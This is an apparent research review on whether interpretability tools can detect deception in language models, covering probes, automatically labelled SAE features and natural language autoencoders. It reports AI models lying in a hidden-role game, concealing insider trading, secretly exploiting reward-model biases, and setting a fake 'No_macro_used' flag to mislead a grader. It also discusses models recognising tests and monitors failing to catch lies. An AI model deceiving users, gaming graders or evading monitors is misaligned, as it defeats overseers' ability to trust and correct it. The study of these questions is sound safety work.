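A probe must detect more than subject matter to work on new subjects, and more than style to separate identically worded replies. The probe could have failed either test, so the researcher's choice of examples did not guarantee its success. But a lie detector that passed every test in this section would show only that a model registers when its statements are false. A model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request would also register this, though its goal might be to help the user rather than deceive them.

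Similarly, a probe for graders is not enough to establish that a model is trying to please its grader. Anthropic's direction for awareness of grading, for example, could transfer to essays, exams and code even if it tracked only the topic of grading.

To test for the goal, a researcher could train the probe on coding tasks in which the grader and the user want different things, labeling each example by whose wishes the model followed. She would then fix the probe's direction and threshold and ask colleagues to write new tasks of another kind that never mention a grader. Pleasing the grader should take more effort than pleasing the user in half of these tasks and less in the other half, so that a probe for effort would fail. If the probe still predicted whose wishes the model would follow, and steering along its direction changed the model's choices as well as its explanations, she would have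 evidence about what guides those choices. She would still need to rule out the possibility that the model follows the grader only because it mistakes the grader's preferences for the developer's instructions.

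## Scoring studies of labels written by language models

Unlike probes, SAE features have no names until someone labels them, and a large dictionary has too many to label by hand. Researchers now use language models to write most of the labels, and usually to check them too.

### How the pipeline works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to single neurons in GPT-2:

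1. Show GPT-4 some texts with the neuron's activation at each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Give a language model the description and other texts, without the activations, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation at each token.
3. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

If $s_t$ is the predicted activation at token $t$, $a_t$ is the real one, and bars denote averages, the score is the correlation

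$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}.$$

In simulation scoring, one language model writes a label for a neuron, and a second imitates the neuron by predicting its activity from the label. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. OpenAI released descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, and called them imperfect.

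Later pipelines give the scorer simpler tasks. In detection scoring, the scorer uses the label to decide which of several texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues used on random networks, the scorer judges whether marked tokens fit the label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with a label about the "tight end", a position in American football. The correct example marks "tight end" in a sentence about a player, and the incorrect one marks "about" and "men" in a sentence about coaches.

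These methods are cheap. EleutherAI, which developed one such pipeline, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Most of the money goes on checking the labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to label 540 features from the 40 texts that most activated each one. The labels cost about $5 and the scores $45.

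### Why a wrong label can score well

A label can fail these tests because the activations come from the network and don't depend on the scorer's judgement of the label. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, Bills and colleagues themselves recognised that a score cannot show whether a label captures what a neuron does or something correlated with it.

Suppose a feature responds to secrecy, and a language model labels it "deception" because most of the texts it was shown involved both. The scorer reads 100 new texts that activate the feature, 85 of which involve deception, and 100 random texts that don't activate it, 2 of which involve deception. Predictions based on the label are correct for 85% of the first group and 98% of the second, an average of 91.5%. If the random texts are replaced with 100 stories about brazen lies, such as a child with chocolate on his face who denies eating any, the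 predictions for that group are all wrong, because the stories involve deception but don't activate the feature. The average drops to 42.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The score therefore depends on whether the test includes texts that distinguish the label from rival labels. Templeton and colleagues chose such texts by hand for a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python. The feature was also active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on misspelled English prose, so it did not detect typing errors in general. It was also active on division by zero, which involves no misspelling. They concluded that the feature represents a broad range of errors in code, a conclusion that any of these tests could have ruled out.

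Tests of labels are harder to design for abstract concepts. Templeton and colleagues could measure how often the concept was present when a feature was active. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature is active when the concept is present, because it is hard to produce an unbiased set of texts about a concept. This second measure matters more for a deception monitor, because a feature that is active only on deception could still miss most of it.

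A scoring test can also contain clues that have nothing to do with the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. A rule that checked only whether the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. This doesn't prove that the language models used the same clue, but anyone using such a test to judge labels should first check how well a scorer can do without them.

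On texts without this clue, simulation with the real labels still gave an average correlation of 0.331 over 49 features. Shuffling the labels between features lowered this to 0.013. That is good evidence that the labels carry information about their own features, though a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation in activity unexplained.

Even an accurate label may not distinguish a feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) studied labels that human experts had written for 722 features from two models. Picking out one of 722 features takes about 9.5 bits of information, and the labels supplied about 6.65. The remaining uncertainty of 2.85 bits is equivalent to a choice between about seven equally likely features ($2^{2.85} \approx 7.2$). For example, several features were labelled "plural nouns", but according to the experts' notes,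 one is active in algebra and another in scientific writing. If a dictionary has seven features labelled "deception", a researcher who monitors only one of them may miss the relevant one.

### What the most activating texts leave out

Labellers usually see the texts on which a feature is most active, and these can be misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined an early language model from Google. The sentences from the website Quora that most activated one neuron were all questions about the meaning of a song. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described events on particular dates, and the sentences from novels described characters taking objects, such as a document or a walkie-talkie, out of a pocket or bag. A researcher who had only one of these collections would have confidently chosen a label that did not fit the other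 two.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without knowing whether a group contained the top sentences for some direction or a random selection. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the groups for neurons and 14% of the groups of randomly selected sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the groups for random directions, which nobody would expect to stand for a concept. Across four collections of text, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

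Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences in a collection that lie furthest along any direction are therefore likely to come from one small neighbourhood and resemble one another, and that neighbourhood differs from one collection to the next.

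Their results are for neurons and random directions in BERT, and SAE features are more selective. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, found features much easier to interpret than neurons. But even the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature they studied was weakly active on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. A labeller who sees only the texts that activate the feature most would miss this. Some pipelines show the labeller a wider range of texts. *Group-SAE* (2024) used ten that activate the feature and ten random ones.

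A label can also fail when the same content appears in another form. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) points out that existing tests usually stay within one language. It cites evidence that text in a language with its own script activates largely different features when written in Latin letters. In a small test, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was strongly active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and scripts.

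### Claude's secrecy feature

The best evidence that a safety-relevant feature's label is meaningful comes from interventions. Templeton and colleagues labelled one feature "secrecy or discreteness" because it was active on passages about covert operations, anonymous gifts and things left unsaid. When they set it to five times its highest observed activation and let Claude 3 Sonnet reason on a scratchpad before answering, Claude planned to lie to the user and keep a secret.

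They also tried to correct an untruthful answer. When they asked Claude to forget a word, it replied that it had, although it can't forget text that is still in the conversation. A feature for "internal conflicts and dilemmas" was active just before the answer. When they set this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude gave the word and said that it could not really forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

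These results make it unlikely that the labels are arbitrary, because Claude's behaviour changed in ways that matched them when it could have produced nonsense or changed the subject. But the published cases are selected examples, and the activations were beyond the range seen in normal use. The experiments show that forcing these features to be active can cause or prevent a false statement, but not that a deception feature is active whenever Claude lies. The feature that drew attention before Claude's false answer was labelled as internal conflict.

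### Lies without deception features

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for deception features while models were lying. They based their test on the board game Secret Hitler. The prompt contains five finished rounds of play and assigns the model the role of the Fascists' secret leader. The model wins if the other players elect it president, and they ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them.

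In a study by DeLeeuw and colleagues, all 38 models lied at least once. For Google's Gemma 2, they used a public set of SAEs to examine features whose labels suggested lying, such as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech". Most of these features were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. Results were similar for a few transcripts from an earlier study in which an AI stockbroker conceals insider trading from its managers.

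They then tried to stop the lying in Llama 3.3 70B, using a version of the game with snails and slugs instead of political parties. They adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, identity and concealment. The model, which led the slugs, claimed to be a snail whether the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was at its minimum or its maximum. Adjusting a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool was working.

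There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie, but the text became badly incoherent. Raising a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions, which would have been hard to predict from its label. Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly, as the label might suggest.

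In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues used all the features together, whatever their labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and sorted the responses into "engagement" (the model made the trade), "helpful" (it found the trade but didn't carry it out) and "refusal" (everything else). On a map that places similar activations close together, engagement and refusal formed separate clusters.

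The groups differ in whether the model traded, not in whether it told the truth, so this doesn't show that unlabelled features detect lies. The features that differed most between the groups had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns", and these should be more active when a model places an order. The prompts also varied, so the clusters may partly reflect the prompts' wording.

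DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They had no budget for computing, ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, and lost some of their records when a website closed. The prompt told the models to "play this game ruthlessly to win", so the lies were not spontaneous. "Rarely active" is too vague to calculate a likelihood ratio, which would require knowing how often the features were active in both lies and honest speeches from the same game.

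### What could explain the silence?

The simplest explanation is that the labels are wrong. A language model wrote them after reading a small number of texts, and some labels written this way don't describe the feature at all. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a feature that activates on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but which Neuronpedia labels as technical terms. If a wrong label were the problem, the "deception and betrayal" feature should also fail to activate on new stories about betrayal.

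The label may instead correctly name a topic. Novels and news reports often discuss deception, and a feature for that topic would be active on "he had betrayed her trust". It could also be active on the rules of the game, which discuss lying at length, but inactive on the lie "I am a Liberal", which is about politics and doesn't mention deceit. The secrecy feature could be active for a similar reason, because the game is about hidden roles. A researcher could check this by testing whether the feature is just as active when the model admits to being the Fascist leader.

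Alternatively, the label may be right and "deception" may be the wrong word for the behaviour. In a bluffing game, all the players know that others may lie, and the model was prompted to win. Bluffing at poker isn't usually dishonest, and a network might represent a bluff differently from a lie to someone who trusts it. DeLeeuw and colleagues count any false claim about the model's party as deception, whatever the model believes. This makes deception easy to measure but doesn't distinguish bluffs from lies that betray trust. If the feature were active when a model lied to a user outside any game, its inactivity during the game would not be evidence against the label.

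Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the dictionary may also have contributed if narrower features have absorbed the general one. In any case, a monitor that relied on these features in Gemma 2 would have missed most of the lies.

The failure to stop the lying is weaker evidence against the labels. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied SAE features in GPT-2 small that are active for particular names when the model completes sentences such as "John gave a drink to". Removing one feature weakened the model's preference for the matching name, as expected. But the model still gave the right name on 98% of the prompts after Munigety removed fifteen such features together. Llama could likewise go on lying without a feature that normally contributes to its lies. Templeton and colleagues got their effects by amplifying features, whereas suppressing features can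 fail whenever the network has another route to the same answer. Templeton and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with those of DeLeeuw and colleagues, even before considering the differences between the models.

### When language models check each other

A researcher deciding whether to trust the label "deception" can look up its score, but the score came from a language model. She could use a second language model to check the scorer, but then she would have to decide whether to trust the second model. This regress resembles the experimenter's regress, and it is worse if the models were trained on much the same text and make the same mistakes.

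A calculation with invented numbers shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose 70% of labels are right, and a judge approves 90% of the right ones. If the judge approves only 20% of the wrong ones, the chance that an approved label is right is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.91.$$

If the judge tends to miss the same errors as the labeller and approves 80% of the wrong labels, the chance that an approved label is right is only about 72%, barely above the original 70%.

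The risk of using one model to both write and score labels depends on the scoring task. *ScopeSAE* (2026) used GPT-4o to describe and score each feature in a single prompt, so any misreading of the texts could affect both, although it also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of human annotators. Detection and simulation are safer even when one model does both jobs, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did for *Group-SAE*, because they compare the scorer's predictions with the network's activations.

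But an error that both models share can go undetected here too. Suppose a feature is active on spy stories, and both models strongly associate spy stories with deception. The first model labels the feature "deception", and the second correctly predicts that a "deception" feature will be active on spy stories. The label gets a high score because the models share this association, but a researcher who takes it to mean a chatbot lying to its user will misunderstand the feature.

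### Checking labels against people, other models and behaviour

One solution is to have people rate the labels. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, had two researchers rate 25 labels that GPT-5.4-mini had written for features in a small Llama model. The average rating was 0.76 out of 1. The raters' agreement was 0.648, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small.

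People can also judge features without seeing labels. In an intruder test, they try to spot the text that doesn't activate a feature among several that do. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) compared people's accuracy on this test with automated scores for 56 features, and found a correlation of 0.50 with detection scores and 0.69 with fuzzing scores. The automated scores therefore partly track what people notice. However, spotting the intruder shows only that the other texts have something in common, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found that for random directions too.

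People judge labels less independently once they have seen a model's suggestion. For *DECODE* (2026), experts examined features together with groups of similar labels from several language models. One expert could not see what a feature's texts had in common and adopted the models' suggestion, "careful examination of records". The expert found texts that didn't fit only after rereading them. Comparing features was more useful. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label seemed accurate by itself, and the expert noticed the odd division only when reading the two side by side.

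Another approach is to vary the labeller. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, had Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini label the same features, with Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout. They also varied the collection of text, the random sample of activating texts and the wording of the labels. For each change, they calculated

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

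where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in a single feature's score when the conditions change. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score. Around 0, the score says almost nothing lasting about the feature, and estimates can fall slightly below that. The table gives the values for two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B.

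| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random sample of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Labelling model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Changing the labeller mattered less than changing the texts, at least for simulation and detection. With a new random sample, the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. Average scores hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at averages would not notice. Some variation between collections may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code should do badly on novels, but that can't explain the differences between two random samples from one collection. A high score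 from one sample is therefore a poor reason to choose a particular "deception" feature as a monitor.

The moderate agreement between labellers also does little to show that the labels are right, because Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini could share an error. Disagreement can be more informative. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, researchers trained models to describe features and investigated cases where the descriptions didn't match the existing automatic labels. They blamed the existing label in 43.5% of these cases, the trained model in 27%, and the language model that judged the match in 11%. In the remaining 18%, the feature was active too rarely to describe easily. The researchers had to go back to the texts to reach these verdicts, because a disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong.

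A third check is to use the label to predict behaviour. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons in two ways: whether a neuron was active on all and only the texts that the label picked out, and whether changing the neuron had the effect that the label implied. Even the labels with the most confident scores had high error rates and little or no causal effect. SAE features might do better than neurons, but when they are active can also be a poor guide to their effect. In Munigety's study of one task in one small model, the features that responded most selectively to one name tended to have weaker effects on the output (a correlation of −0.56). When Munigety rephrased the sentences, the features were still active on the right names, but their effects shrank considerably.

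Habibi and colleagues used 75 labelled features to predict which harmful requests their Llama model would refuse. Their predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the features carried some information about the model's behaviour. But the direction of the effect was not what the labels suggest. For example, a feature labelled "stereotyping protected groups as inferior" predicted that the model would comply. The label may well describe the request correctly, and the model may simply be bad at refusing such requests. Similarly, an accurately labelled "deception" feature could be more active when a model declines to deceive someone than when it lies, and a researcher would have to compare the two cases to find out.

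## Free-text descriptions of activations

The label "deception" is too short to show whether a model is lying or declining to lie. A verbaliser could make that distinction because it describes a single activation in whole sentences. A second language model writes those sentences, but readers can easily mistake them for the first model's own report of what it is thinking.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a way to train verbalisers. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text.

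### From an activation to text and back

Each round of training works as follows:

1. Run the model under study on a text, take the activation $h$ at one layer and one token, and scale it to length 1.
2. Give $h$ to the verbaliser, a copy of the same model. A fixed prompt asks for a description of a vector, and $h$ takes the place of one of the prompt's tokens.
3. Give the description to the reconstructor, another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. A learned linear adjustment turns its activation at the last token into the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$.
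4. Reward the verbaliser with $-\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$, and train the reconstructor to make the same distance smaller.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The fraction is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average. NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

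The reward has no term for whether the text is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it also doesn't require the text to be readable or to relate to the activation's content.

### Where the words come from

Training is unstable when the verbaliser and reconstructor start as plain copies of the model, because the model has never received a middle-layer activation as input in place of a word. The untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both a warm start by first training them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude for the four or five features most important to a language model for predicting the next words, telling it to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". They then trained the verbaliser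 to produce Claude's summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its summaries are one language model's guesses about what another represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text rather than conversations, where Claude might have speculated about the assistant's motives.

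Two further choices keep the verbaliser writing this way. It is prompted for the vector's "semantic content", which presupposes that the vector has content that words can express. During reinforcement learning, a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty discourages it from moving away from the word choices it learned in the warm start. This penalty helps keep the text fluent, so fluency is not evidence that a description is accurate.

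Reinforcement learning might still correct a bad start if false statements made activations harder to rebuild. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code. In one version, they ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, presumably because descriptions have a length limit and a sentence that never varies wastes space.

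In another version, they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. After the warm start, the reconstructor explained 0.33 of the variance, compared with 0.61 for normal summaries. By the end of reinforcement learning the gap had almost closed, to 0.68 against 0.70. But by then Claude Opus 4.8 judged only 0.7% of the claims from the verbaliser warm-started on false summaries to be true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal verbaliser, which was down from 21% after its warm start.

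One likely reason is that Claude's false summaries still quoted the last words of the text correctly. When Zhang and Turner kept only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the last token, the NLA still explained 0.67 of the variance. The other paragraphs apparently add little to the reconstruction, so training does little to make them true.

The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used for it, so a larger verbaliser may depend less on its warm start. But a warm start from falsehoods led to nearly the same reconstruction score, so a good score is poor evidence that the warm start was good.

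### What the descriptions have helped to find

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions on the rhyme that Lindsey and colleagues had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and at the line break the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two results and $\alpha$ as a chosen strength, they replaced the model's activation with

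$$h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and one line ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". A vector made from text about a mouse might also promote the word "mouse" regardless of what the model had planned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and consider their edit from "reward" to "penalty" better evidence because it didn't mention odd numbers.

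A case involving foreign languages is more convincing, because the confirmation came from the training data rather than from the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The model seemed fixated on the user's supposed first language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply. They searched for such examples, which might not have existed, and found some.

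They also tested the method on a model trained to keep a secret. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. The study listed 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal why. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models.

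Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing any training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably observed with earlier tools. SAEs did not help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read a description of this as a known bias of reward models. An NLA also improved the results of agents that could search all the training data. But when agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and the NLA did not improve the results.

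The result shows that the tool can help an auditor, but it is weaker evidence about what the model's activations represented as it wrote the recipe. The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained information about the fictional study and could have used that, rather than the activations, to make the connection to reward models. The result also depended on the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an ordinary model for an unknown goal would not have earlier work to guide the choice of layer.

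### Useful descriptions with false details

Many of the claims in these descriptions are false. Zhang and Turner quote Anthropic's figures for the Opus 4.6 verbaliser, which show that 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They advise reading for recurring themes and treating the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means.

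They measured accuracy only for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. They had no such check for claims about what the model was planning or suspecting. They also warn that the verbaliser, because it is a full language model, could infer things the activation doesn't contain.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, a September preprint, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs on three open models and had another language model check each claim against the text. They found that the share of false claims rose during training, whereas another group had found that it stayed roughly flat. Across training, the correlation between variance explained and an index of unsupported claims and writing faults was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. These results show that researchers can't rely on better reconstruction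 to remove the errors, but not that it causes them, since almost any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

In four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a language model that read only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. For example, one source text explains that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbaliser's description gave several wrong names but conveyed that the text was about someone's real name.

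### Does the model believe it is being tested?

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. The test checks whether the model will blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him or mention any suspicion that it was being tested, but one of the verbaliser's descriptions of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

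Nobody can observe directly whether the model believed this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often such descriptions occur and changed conditions that ought to affect the belief. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as aware if a language model judged that any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. This rule magnifies small error rates. If each description independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the rule would flag 39% of transcripts ($1 - 0.99^{50}$). The researchers therefore use the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes anything.

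The measure changed as they predicted in three comparisons:

- It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, it flagged two.
- It rose when they added a direction for being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it.
- It fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations that they had Claude rewrite to be more realistic, though several of the differences were within noise. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab.

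These results make it unlikely that the verbaliser mentions tests at random. But Šekrst and Geld object that the results don't show the state behind the descriptions is a belief. A state that encodes how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond in the same way. Rewriting the chemistry question makes it both less like a test and less artificial, so a fall in the measure fits both hypotheses equally well.

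Some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples fit this alternative. They counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, although a model can recognise the format of a well-known coding benchmark without concluding that anyone is testing it. Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure also picks up evaluation as a topic. The steering result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads. Any verbaliser able to read that direction should then mention tests more often.

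A researcher could separate the two hypotheses by varying how artificial a prompt looks independently of the evidence that it is a test. For example, a student who wants help with revision might paste in exam questions, which look artificial even though the use is real. Another prompt could be a natural-sounding request with a credible notice that it is part of a test. A state that tracks artificiality should be stronger for the exam questions, while a belief about being tested should show the reverse.

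Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the verbaliser to asking the model whether a transcript came from an evaluation, although asking would be easier. They argue that the question might prompt the model to work out something it had not considered earlier, and that a deceptive model might lie. They suggest that the verbaliser may be more honest because its reward depends on describing the activation fully. Šekrst and Geld reply that a description can fully identify a state without explaining what the state does.

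### Identifying an activation without explaining it

This reply is the core of Šekrst and Geld's criticism. Suppose a verbaliser writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of apologetic words identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs. The rest is an explanation of what the activation does. Replacing that explanation with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the reconstructed vector. An intervention could distinguish the two explanations, because they predict different effects.

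In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The verbaliser described this as a trick to mislead a grader. Good reconstruction might support the claim that the activation has something to do with graders, but not the claim that the model's goal was to mislead one. The best evidence for that goal is the variable itself, which is visible in the transcript.

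Šekrst and Geld make an argument but report no experiment. Denamganaï (2026) measured a similar gap in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using an NLA released for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations. The reconstructor stood in for a human reader. It turned each candidate description into a vector, and the description whose vector was closer to the real activation was chosen. This gives the reconstructor an advantage over a human reader, who never sees the activation.

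The verbaliser's description of a conversation beat eight descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against versions in which a language model had changed one claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7% over 35 conversations. The 95% interval, from 47% to 73%, includes chance.

The angles between the vectors explain the difference. The rebuilt activation was already about 22 degrees from the real one, and changing one token moved it by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. If the angle is exactly right, the new error is

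$$\arccos(\cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ) \approx 22.06^\circ,$$

an increase of 0.06 degrees. Denamganaï measured the same average increase for rivals with one false claim. Describing a different conversation added almost 24 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor penalised a faithful paraphrase more than a falsehood in the original words.

Denamganaï predicted that fluent false rivals would be harder to reject than descriptions with one word swapped mechanically. This prediction failed, as the swaps scored at chance, between 48% and 51%. The reconstructor may therefore be slightly sensitive to truth.

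The 60.2% figure may also understate the method's sensitivity. Denamganaï assumed that the verbaliser's original description was true, but Lek and colleagues found that most claims from a released verbaliser for the same model were unsupported by the text. If the original claim was false in half of the pairs, and the reconstructor was at chance on those, it must have been right about 70% of the time on the rest. The rival descriptions concerned only facts about the conversation, so the experiment did not test how well the method distinguishes claims about plans or intentions.

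In the July preprint *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) checked 1,517 specific claims from a released verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B, replacing each with a false alternative and looking for a drop in the reconstruction score. Between 1.6% and 4.2% of the replacements caused a drop, depending on the threshold. These figures are lower bounds because the test is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the score collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, and it held up under paraphrasing. This suggests that reconstruction depends on the gist of a description and hardly at all on particular facts.

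Dingeto found a more serious problem in small artificial models, where the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, most of this dependence disappeared. Larger NLAs show little sign of such codes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, reconstruction barely worsened. In Denamganaï's experiment, having an outside model reword a description typically moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as replacing the description with one from another conversation.

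### Proposed remedies

None of this work appears to have been peer-reviewed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in Anthropic's own online series, and Zhang and Turner published on a research forum. The papers by Šekrst and Geld, Dingeto, and Lek and colleagues are preprints with no journal or conference listed, and Denamganaï's is marked as a draft. All four critical experiments include Qwen2.5-7B, so they are not fully independent of one another.

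Lek and colleagues propose a different reward because reconstruction error can fail to reward a true and useful description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero. For vectors of length 1, the lowest expected error is $2 - 2\|\mu\|$, where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. The error is therefore 2 with or without "horizontal", and the verbaliser earns nothing for it. Their Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If the copy points somewhere between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to infer that the activation points right, so the verbaliser earns a reward.

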